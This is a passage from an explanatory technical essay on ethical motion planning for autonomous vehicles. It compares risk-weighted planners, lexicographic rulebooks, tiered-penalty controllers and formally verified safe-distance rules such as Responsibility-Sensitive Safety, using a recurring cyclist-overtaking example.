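| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Everyone did better under the ethical planner than under the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and increased harm to the car's own occupants by about 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car, but harm to other third parties, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07, or about a third, compared with 0.51 for the occupants. Total harm fell by only 2%.

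Most of the protection for vulnerable road users seems to come from counting their risk at all. Using the average-risk term alone cut their harm from 3.41 to 1.58. Adding the equality and worst-harm terms at the survey weights lowered it only to 1.50 and slightly raised total harm. The equality term alone protected them best but left the car's occupants much worse off. The worst-harm term alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, as one would expect, since it leaves out probability.

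These differences amount to one or two expected injuries in 2,000 scenarios, and Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had little accident data. The scenarios are also much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, because their designers deliberately made many of them critical. The best entries in CommonRoad's 2023 planning competition solved only 36% to 50% of its problems.

The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the self-driving car. A vehicle behind might roll slowly into it, which a real driver would be unlikely to do. The fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility term, the one that most resembles blame, because if nobody else can brake or swerve, the self-driving car has to prevent every collision, whoever is at fault.

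Geisslinger also varied the maximum acceptable risk, first with the standard planner and then with the ethical one:

| R_max | Average risk, standard planner | Average risk, ethical planner | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 10.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.13 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.62 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
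| 10⁻⁶ | 8.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.73 |

The best limit cut total harm by 21%, far more than switching from selfish to ethical weights did, but it left each group's share of the harm largely unchanged.

A stricter limit was not always safer, probably partly because the planner considers every trajectory when none meets the limit. If the available trajectories have risks of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², a limit of 10⁻⁴ excludes only the second. Neither meets a limit of 10⁻⁵, so the planner considers both, and a planner without risk terms may choose the more dangerous one. The ethical planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk cost in that case, and its average risk hardly rose. Geisslinger attributes the increase in harm at 10⁻⁶ to the fixed traffic, in which slowing down or stopping can cause a crash.

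### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend any weights. They say these should come from a social consensus among all road users, and that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones. In 2021 they left open whether everyone should have the same setting. Gogoll and Müller argue that a common setting should be mandatory because they think it serves society best. Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that lets owners choose between altruism and egoism, with higher insurance premiums for selfish settings.

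Geisslinger's dissertation uses an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to try to measure how people want risk to be distributed. The survey follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness best when they do not know which position they will occupy. Participants chose nine times between two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In one choice, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the worst harm, 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both. The gap between the two people's risks is 0.4 larger in A, while the worst possible harm is 0.4 higher in B, so anyone who picks A gives more weight to avoiding the worst harm than to equality. Together, the nine answers narrow down each participant's weights.

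Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the original 273. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to average risk, 34.7% to worst harm and 11.7% to equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of these participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the model fits most people's choices fairly well.

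With these averages, the equality weight is about 22% of the average-risk weight. In the two-term version of the cyclist example, that is enough for the planner to choose the wide pass over the close one. It is also low enough that, without a responsibility discount, raising the risk to the safest person does not improve a plan's score.

Geisslinger and colleagues asked for a consensus, but Geisslinger calls the survey averages a compromise. Participants' weights for worst harm varied by about 85 percentage points. About 80% of the participants were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. Geisslinger suggests that later surveys ask people which settings they could accept.

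The survey weights also do not fully determine how the planner behaves. The example question uses harm unchanged, whereas the planner raises it to the power γ. Without this step, a worst harm of 0.1 would far outweigh average risks of around 0.00003. With γ = 4, the same harm counts as only 0.0001. Engineers choose γ by experiment to bring the terms onto a similar scale, so they also decide how much the public's 34.7% weight affects the car's driving.

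The survey also had no question about delay. Geisslinger set the weights for risk, speed and lane position by experiment and kept them fixed in every comparison. He tested the ethical principles one at a time and in one combination, but did not vary the trade-off between risk and speed, which determines whether the car waits behind the cyclist.

TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), a university press release, announced that the researchers would test the software in traffic on EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. Geisslinger's dissertation, accepted in April 2024, still lists these tests as future work. Speed is one obstacle. The prototype needs about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on one core of a laptop processor, plus 107 milliseconds for predictions and reachable areas in a scene with five other road users. Evaluating 25 trajectories therefore takes about 175 milliseconds, but the planner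 is supposed to choose a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel computing to close the gap, since the computer can evaluate each trajectory separately.

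## Ranking rules in a fixed order

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can always outweigh a loss on another. In the cyclist example, the weight on each second of delay determined whether the car waited or overtook. A planner that ranks its goals never makes this trade, because it considers delay only when the options are tied on every higher-ranked goal.

Wang, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to collisions in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller* (2020). Their controller ranks the road users near the car and reduces the risk of hitting them in that order. Model predictive control replans after every step, so the controller applies the ranking again each time.

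### Solving one level at a time

The usual way to compute a ranked plan is to solve one optimisation problem per goal. The planner finds the lowest achievable value of the top goal, then the lowest value of the next goal among the trajectories that achieve it, and so on down the list. At level i it solves:

minimise cᵢ(x), subject to cⱼ(x) = cⱼ* for every j < i

Here x is a trajectory, cᵢ measures how badly it does on goal i, and cⱼ* is the best value found at level j. The name "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

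This scheme's weakness is that exact ties are rare when goals are continuous quantities. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trajectories, where lower scores are better. The first scores 3.005 on the top goal and 100 on the next, while the second scores 3.006 and 2. A strict order picks the first, although it is only 0.001 better on the top goal and far worse on the next.

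A ranking therefore works best with goals that a trajectory can satisfy completely. If ten trajectories all stay in the lane, they tie on lane keeping, and the planner compares them on the next goal. Collision risks rarely tie. The Munich planner's bell curves never quite reach zero, so almost every trajectory carries some risk to everyone nearby, and the amounts differ. If the top goal is to minimise one person's risk, the planner will hardly ever use the second goal.

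### The cyclist example in ranked order

Suppose the planner ranks the cyclist's risk first, then the oncoming driver's risk, the occupant's risk and delay. The cyclist's risk is 0.001 if the car waits (A), 0.002 if it overtakes wide (B) and 0.012 if it overtakes close (C). The planner chooses A because it has the lowest risk to the cyclist, and it never compares the delays. It would still choose A if the delay were 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds, or if B's risk to the cyclist were 0.0010001.

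Many people would find this too cautious. An engineer could loosen the rule by treating small differences in risk as ties, but would have to do so at more than one level. If the planner ignores differences of up to 0.001 in the cyclist's risk, A and B tie at the first level, but A wins at the second because it poses no risk to the oncoming driver. For B to win on delay, the planner must also ignore differences of 0.006 in the oncoming driver's risk and 0.005 in the occupant's.

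Comparing trajectories in pairs with a tolerance can also make preferences circular. Suppose three trajectories differ only in the risk to a cyclist and the delay. The first has a risk of 0.001 and a delay of 20 seconds, the second has 0.002 and 10 seconds, and the third has 0.003 and no delay. If risks that differ by up to 0.001 count as tied, the planner ranks the second above the first and the third above the second, because each is faster. But it ranks the first above the third, because their risks differ by 0.002, so none of the three is best.

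Measuring every trajectory against a fixed limit avoids the circle. All risks up to the limit count as zero, and above it only the excess counts. The table applies the same limit to all three people:

| Limit on each person's risk | Result at each level | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | all exceed it for the cyclist, A by the least | A |
| 0.005 | C exceeds it for the cyclist, B for the oncoming driver | A |
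| 0.01 | C exceeds it for the cyclist, A and B tie on all risks | B |
| 0.015 | all tie on all risks | B or C |

The limits largely determine how much risk to the cyclist the planner accepts to reduce delay, as the weight on delay did in the weighted sum, and they are just as easy to overlook. The ranking puts the cyclist first and delay last, but a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the car will wait. Unlike a weight, a limit also creates a sharp cutoff. With a limit of 0.01, the planner would raise the cyclist's risk from 0.001 to 0.009 to save a single second, but would not raise it to 0.011 to save an hour.

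### Rulebooks

Designers who rank rules in a fixed order must decide every question of priority, including those that nobody has settled. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a more flexible structure, which they used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations. An outcome is the movements of everyone in the scene, including the car. Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what a car should do when it has to break a rule. Under a speed-limit rule that gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, slowing down doesn't improve a speeding car's score unless the car gets back under the limit. If the rule instead measures how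 long the car spends above 45 km/h, a shorter violation scores better. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

A rulebook doesn't exclude any option outright, so the car can still pick the least terrible outcome when all of them are terrible. A planner with only hard constraints would have no answer if every option violated one.

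A rulebook ranks its rules by priority, but the ranking may be partial. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or the rulebook can leave their order unspecified. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this is the lexicographic order.

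A rulebook can put the cyclist's and the oncoming driver's risks at the top without ranking one above the other. Waiting is still the best option, because neither person is safer under B or C than if the car waits. But if the car could not wait, the rulebook would not rank B against C, since B is safer for the cyclist and C for the driver. Censi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a regulator can settle what it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers.

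They allow three ways to fill in what is missing:

- **Ranking two rules whose order was open.** Putting the cyclist first selects B, and putting the driver first selects C.
- **Merging rules of equal rank into one**, for example by adding them with positive weights. If the cyclist's risk has weight a and the driver's has weight b, B wins as long as b is less than about 1.67 times a.
- **Adding a new rule below all the others.** A manufacturer could add passenger comfort in this way.

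Censi and colleagues proved that none of these steps can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A national rulebook could therefore rank above local ones, and local ones above a manufacturer's own. The guarantee doesn't cover rules inserted higher up. If the rulebook ranks the cyclist first and a manufacturer adds its occupant's risk above that, the preference for B over C reverses. Adding a safety rule that a regulator had forgotten can also reverse preferences, so amending the top of a rulebook means checking everything below it again.

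An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much the highest-ranked rules matter. They made the planner of a Renault Zoe respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 m to stop. With a single rule against collisions, measured by impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by someone else. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The impact was harder but not the car's fault, which is good for the manufacturer's liability but not obviously for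 the people in either vehicle.

The rulebook in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be settled, and wanted public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, to decide the other priorities that affect safety and liability. They said engineers could learn some of the less critical priorities from data.

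### Why large weights only imitate a ranking

A weighted sum is much easier to optimise than a ranking, so engineers often try to reproduce the ranking with very large weights. Suppose the planner considers only the cyclist's risk and the delay, and each second of delay costs 1. It prefers A to B only if the extra 0.001 of risk in B costs more than the 20 seconds in A:

w × 0.001 > 20, so w > 20,000

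If the difference in risk were 0.0001, the weight would have to exceed 200,000. If the delay were also a minute instead of 20 seconds, the weight would have to exceed 600,000. However large the weight, some difference in risk is small enough that the planner makes the trade the ranking forbids.

Many planners square the violations, which makes small ones count even less. The squares of 0.002 and 0.001 differ by only 0.000003, so a planner would need a weight of almost 6.7 million to choose A over B.

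In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues cite a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no function can turn a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities into a single score. Suppose cyclist risk ranks first and delay second. At every level of risk, a delay of 0 seconds must score better than a delay of 20, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different risk levels cannot overlap, because a lower risk must always score better, whatever the delay. But there are uncountably many risk levels, and the number line has room for only countably many separate gaps.

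Finite weights do work if the quantities come in steps and have a maximum. If a planner rounds the cyclist's risk to steps of 0.001 and delay to whole seconds, and no delay exceeds 60 seconds, a weight of 61 per step of risk reproduces the ranking exactly. But the planner then treats risks that round to the same step as equal, so the step size is another tolerance.

### Computing a ranked plan

Optimising the rules one level at a time preserves their order without large weights, but it takes time and can commit the car too early. The planner optimises the top rules without regard to the lower ones, and if it settles on a poor solution, optimising the lower rules cannot undo it. For example, the planner might satisfy the top rules by stopping behind a queue and never find a trajectory that satisfies them equally well by changing lanes.

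Penlington and colleagues propose lexicographic descent to avoid this. It uses a weighted sum whose weights start equal or close together and move apart as the solver runs, so all the rules can influence the search early on. They proved that the method approaches a stationary point of the top rule, where small changes to the trajectory no longer improve how well it satisfies that rule. This may be a local solution rather than the best one, and solving level by level offers the same guarantee.

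How fast the weights separate strongly affects whether the solver finds the correct ranked solution. In a test problem with two rules, Penlington and colleagues started the solver from 10,000 random points. When the ratio between the weights grew by 10% per step, only 2.5% of the runs reached that solution. When the ratio grew by a constant amount per step, 73.5% did, and all of them did when it grew more slowly still.

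For driving, the weights are set to spread apart very slowly. After k steps, each rule weighs (k + 1)^(1/8) times as much as the one below it, and the solver stops after 480 steps. At that point the factor is about 2.2, so the top rule of five weighs only about 22 times as much as the bottom one. The method recovers a strict ranking only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so the plan the car follows does not strictly enforce the ranking.

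They compared the two methods on 150 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. With a tolerance of 0.001 per rule, the methods tied in 117. Lexicographic descent had a lower average violation of each of the five rules, mostly because level-by-level solving failed badly in a few scenarios. In two of these, the car left the road and stopped.

They also built a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam, and varied the car's starting position and speed to get 15 versions. With level-by-level solving, the car stayed behind the jam every time. With lexicographic descent, it changed lanes in 14 versions, and the result ranked better in 13 of the 15. In the other two, the car briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. These figures also depend on the tolerance of 0.001. The average violation of the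 top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038 with lexicographic descent and 0.00006 with level-by-level solving. A strict ranking of those averages would put level-by-level solving ahead, regardless of the results on the other four rules.

Halder and colleagues instead make the ranking exact by dividing violations into steps. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually get past the obstacle". The logic also gives each rule a degree of violation, and the planner sorts that degree into numbered intervals. In one example, collision has one violation interval, progress has six and lane keeping has three. Zero always means full compliance. The total score is:

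score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + 1 × lane keeping

The worst possible result on progress and lane keeping scores 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, less than the 32 points for a collision. The planner can therefore follow the ranking of the intervals exactly by minimising a single number. A trajectory that passes a broken-down vehicle and returns to the lane scores 5, one that stays behind it scores 20, and one that hits it scores 48.

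Compliance has its own interval, so zero violation never ties with a tiny violation. If the rule in the cyclist example were "pose no risk to the oncoming driver", B could never tie with A on that rule, however wide the other intervals were. To allow a tie, the rule would have to be "pose a risk of at most 0.01", which makes the limit part of the rule.

In 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios with 12 ranked rules, this planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for level-by-level solving. The level-by-level version found no valid solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, but this may be due more to the implementation than to the method, since it used random sampling and discarded every sample that did worse on a higher rule. When both found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for the planner's own 0.2-second time step.

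The choice of intervals has ethical consequences. For these tests, Halder and colleagues gave collisions a single violation interval and put all obstacles under one rule. If a collision is unavoidable, the planner therefore treats a light impact the same as a severe one, and hitting a cyclist the same as hitting a lorry. They point out that engineers could choose other intervals, and several intervals for each type of road user would fix this. Each rule also contains a hidden weight, because the degree of violation combines how far a trajectory strays and for how long. Without the time component, a car that swings out of its lane and returns would get the same score as one that swings out equally far and stays there.

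Halder and colleagues intend this planner as a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies every rule. Because its plans break rules by design, they want a human operator or an automatic checker to approve each one. If neither does, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Separated penalties in real time

If fast computation matters more than an exact ranking, engineers can group the rules into tiers and penalise violations in each tier much more heavily than those in the tier below. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller, W-SQP, built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

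| Tier | Penalty weight | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1: safety | 100,000,000 | distance to other road users, road edge |
| 2: regulation | 100,000 | speed limit, red lights, staying near the route |
| 3: comfort | 100 | braking, jerk, sideways acceleration |
| 4: efficiency | 1 | following distance |

The vehicle's physical limits on steering, acceleration and speed are hard constraints. Every constraint in the table is soft, including collision avoidance. At each time step, each tier has one slack, which is the amount by which the car may exceed that tier's constraints. The controller squares the slack and multiplies it by the tier's weight.

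Hajieghrary and colleagues say that this produces a bias towards the higher tiers rather than a true ranking. In their published weights, tier 1 has 1,000 times the weight of tier 2, but because the slacks are squared, a slack of 1 in tier 2 carries the same penalty as a slack of about 0.03 in tier 1. Driving 1 m/s over the speed limit for one time step is therefore penalised as much as exceeding the road-edge limit by about 3 cm.

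The shared slack has to be large enough for the worst violation in its tier, so smaller violations in the same tier add no penalty. If the car is already 1 m over the road-edge limit, it can also come 17 cm inside its 3 m buffer around another road user without further penalty. The controller uses the same buffer for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, so it does not rank them, although the rulebook that Hajieghrary and colleagues use to score it puts vulnerable road users above vehicles.

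They tested W-SQP in closed-loop simulation on 150 Waymo scenarios, most of them busy, and compared it with a replay of the human driver's actions. Other vehicles reacted to the car, unlike in the Munich tests. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, W-SQP complied 93.6% of the time and the human replay 93.7%. Before rounding, W-SQP was 0.04 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 points lower to 0.52 points higher. Two simpler planners reached 91.8% and 91.5%.

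The average hides losses on particular rules:

| Rule | Human replay | W-SQP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users | 98.90% | 99.10% | +0.20 |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles | 98.01% | 98.53% | +0.52 |
| Leave room when passing cyclists | 99.26% | 98.91% | −0.35 |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% | −0.96 |
| Keep off surfaces not meant for driving | 99.98% | 97.12% | −2.85 |
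| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% | −2.06 |
| Obey the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% | −2.25 |
| Keep a safe following distance | 85.93% | 88.53% | +2.59 |

The differences for collisions and for passing cyclists could be due to chance, but the others in the table are statistically significant. The losses on road surface and speed came from scenarios in which the car strayed far from the human's path, and they disappeared in the half of the scenarios where it stayed closest.

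Averaging compliance across the 16 rules treats them as equally important, which doesn't suit a controller designed to respect priorities. In a rulebook that ranks road surfaces far above following distance, a gain in following distance does not make up for leaving the road. All the compliance percentages are also inflated, because moments when a rule does not apply count as compliance. A car that meets a cyclist for two seconds in a 19-second scenario scores at least 89% on passing distance even if it passes far too close the whole time.

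W-SQP also used the human driver's recorded path, which would not be available on a real road. Its cost function weakly favours staying close to that path, and one of its tier 2 constraints penalises straying more than 2 m from it. On 50 randomly chosen scenarios, its average deficit was 1.0 point instead of 0.04.

Giving the tiers separate weights helped more than raising all the weights. The deficit was 0.04 points with separate weights, 0.91 with a weight of 10,000 on every tier, and 1.03 with 100,000,000 on every tier. But the controller did not always break lower-tier rules first. It violated its road-edge constraint in 4.9% of time steps and its collision buffer in 2.5%, both in tier 1, compared with 1.6% for the speed limit in tier 2. Many of these violations may have been very small, since squared penalties add almost nothing for tiny violations. The controller logs every violation,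 so an engineer can check afterwards which rule it broke and by how much.

On a workstation, half of the plans took less than about 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, far too long for a car that replans every 100 milliseconds. Hajieghrary and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the solver returns the best plan so far. The median stayed at 28 milliseconds and the maximum fell to 104. About 12% of the plans reached the limit, and average compliance on the 16 rules was 0.4 points above the human replay. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe W-SQP as a prototype and don't claim guaranteed timing or formal safety. W-SQP also received everyone's exact position from the simulator.

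### Ranking uncertain outcomes

The original rulebook compares outcomes after the fact, when everyone's movements are known. A planner has to choose before it knows what a pedestrian will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends the formalism to this case. For each rule, designers choose a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violations into one number, and a threshold γ. The rule then counts only the excess:

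violation of the rule = max(risk − γ, 0)

The risk measure can be the average violation, the worst possible violation, the value at risk or the conditional value at risk. The value at risk is the level that the violation stays below with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The conditional value at risk is roughly the average of the violations beyond that level. Wongpiromsarn proved that the new rules still form a rulebook, so preferences cannot be circular in the way they were with pairwise tolerances in the cyclist example.

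The method can also account for how the car's behaviour affects what other people do. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Whatever the car does, there is at least a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road. If the car slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some people think it is letting them cross. If it brakes hard, the chance is 2%, but the car stops in time. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed and ranks above lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them.

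| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Speed² at impact | Average violation | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 m | 0 | – | 0 | lane keeping |

The same ranking can select any of the four trajectories. If designers accept a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, because that breaks no other rule. If they accept only a lower probability, the car moves over if they tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane and brakes hard if they do not. If they instead use the worst case, with a threshold between 175 and 225, and do not tolerate leaving the lane, the car slows gently. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, but the worst-case measure does not include probability.

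Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone, and that the formalism helps designers explain their choice to regulators. It can do this only if the designers publish the risk measures and thresholds along with the ranking. The probabilities also matter, but those in the example are invented, and a real planner would need a model of how pedestrians respond to a slowing car.

Finding the best trajectory is harder than comparing four of them. Existing rulebook algorithms can be used directly only if the risk measure is an average and violations add up over time, so they can't be used directly with measures that focus on rare disasters. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that works with any risk measure, provided that designers know how fast the risk can change as they change the car's policy, which here is a short list of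 numbers that determines how the car drives.

The algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each. If the risk at one centre is 0.020 and cannot change by more than 0.005 within the box, every policy in the box has a risk of at least 0.015. If the threshold is 0.010 and the algorithm has already found a policy with a risk of 0.012, it can discard the whole box. It splits the remaining boxes into smaller ones until it runs out of time, then moves on to the next rule with the policies that are left.

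When the algorithm stops early, some of these policies are slightly worse than the best one on the higher rule, so the ranking again has a tolerance at every level. Here nobody has to choose the tolerance by hand, because the algorithm calculates an upper bound on how far its answer could be from the best one at each level and reports it with the plan. Under further assumptions, this bound shrinks towards zero as computing time increases. But the number of boxes needed for a given precision grows quickly with the number of parameters that describe a policy, so the method suits policies with few parameters.

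## What formal verification can prove

An algorithm can calculate how close its plan is to the best one under a given ranking, but this doesn't show whether the car will hit someone. Formal verification is meant to answer such questions by proving that a property such as "no collision" holds in every situation that a model of the car and its surroundings allows.

The main argument for proof is that testing takes too long. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) cite American statistics showing that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a manufacturer would have to drive it for more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. They don't think simulation solves this.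 A simulator may predict accidents correctly for one version of a planner but fail for the next because it doesn't model how human drivers react to the car's odd new behaviour.

A proof covers only what is in the model. It can support the claim that the car follows its stated standard, but whether the model matches the road and whether the standard is right are separate questions. On those two, proofs mostly help by forcing engineers to write down their assumptions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) similarly distinguishes verification (checking whether engineers built the system as specified) from validation (checking whether they built the right system), and calls the difference between a model made at design time and the real world the "reality gap".

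### Model checking of ethical choices

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. It works best on software that chooses between a few options by explicit rules. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied a model checker to an agent that picks the least unethical plan available.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes how this agent works. A control layer handles continuous movement, and a software agent above it makes the discrete decisions. Designers give the agent an ethical policy that strictly ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other software labels each plan with the principles it would violate, and the agent picks the plan whose violations are least serious under the policy.

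*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports that verification can prove that an agent selects the most ethical available plan under a specified policy. The proof takes the labels and the list of plans as given, so if a good plan is missing from the list, the agent may correctly choose the best of several bad ones.

In the cyclist example, suppose the policy ranks "do not endanger a person" above "do not delay the passengers", and the labelling software marks a trajectory as dangerous if anyone's risk exceeds 0.01. Only the close pass gets this label, so the agent overtakes wide. If the limit is 0.005, the wide pass also gets the label, because it exposes the occupant and the oncoming driver to a risk of 0.006 each, so the agent waits. A model checker would confirm both choices as correct. The labels also discard the size of each risk, so the agent treats a risk of 0.012 the same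 as a risk of 0.9.

Drechsler and Plump built a small program on similar lines. It counts how many properties an action violates at each priority level and compares actions from the top level down. If two actions violate the same number at every level, the program reports that the ethical model does not determine a choice, and leaves the decision to a person or to some non-ethical goal. They stress that such guarantees are relative to the chosen specification and world model. If the world model classifies a manipulative act as harmless, the program can reach a formally correct decision that is still wrong. They also warn against mistaking a formal ethical model for a proof of "the correct ethics".

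### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, works directly with speeds and distances instead of labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a division of Intel. They want to prove that a car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. Their five rules are based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car must not run into the vehicle ahead, and it must not change lanes recklessly in front of others. It must wait for other drivers to let it go first, even where it has priority, and it must allow for road users it cannot yet see. If it can prevent a crash without causing another, it must do so.

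For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead), or zero if this is negative

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_own, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most b_lead. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers before it stops.

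Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking figures are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the leader. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 = 40.4 m. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 40.4 m |
| own minimum braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
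| response time 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| leader's maximum braking 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 32.0 m |
| leader could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The proof covers the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car first accelerates and then brakes as gently as the model allows. Once the two cars have the same speed, the leader is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that the cars do not touch at either moment. The rear car must begin its response as soon as the gap falls below d, when there is still just enough room to avoid a collision in the worst case. The same argument applies again each time the gap returns to a safe distance or the car sets off after stopping.

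These guarantees depend on numbers that people set by hand, and even a correct proof does not ensure safety if one of those numbers is wrong. Suppose engineers assume that the car can brake at 6 m/s², so it follows at 22 m, but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, and that traffic stops flowing if engineers assume a very high value to be safe. They argue that regulators should set these values, which may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

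If the car entered the other lane to overtake the cyclist, it would also need a safe distance to oncoming traffic. Under RSS, both drivers should then brake. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged, they need 79.5 m between them. Under RSS, the driver on the wrong side of the road should brake harder. If the overtaking car brakes at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 68.8 m.

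A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance between the car and the cyclist. It assumes that the two accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and it requires a small gap to remain at the end. With invented values of 0.5 s for the response time, 1 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and sideways braking, and 0.1 m for the remaining gap, each can drift 0.25 m. The safe distance is then 0.6 m, so both the 0.9 m pass and the 1.5 m pass are allowed. If the sideways acceleration is 2 m/s² instead, each can drift 0.75 m, the safe distance is 1.6 m, and neither pass is allowed.

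The formula sets a cyclist's space by how sharply cyclists swerve, which is easier to measure than how much room they deserve but doesn't settle it. The formula has no term for harm, so a cyclist and a car with the same limits on sideways motion get the same space.

### Machine-checked proofs and monitors

People make mistakes in long proofs, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the RSS distances with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model lets each car choose any acceleration within its limits, so a single proof covers every controller that stays within the rules. They proved that the distances prevent collisions between cars travelling in the same direction and between cars approaching each other. They also proved that the distances are the smallest possible, because with any shorter gap, some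 behaviour that the model allows ends in a collision.

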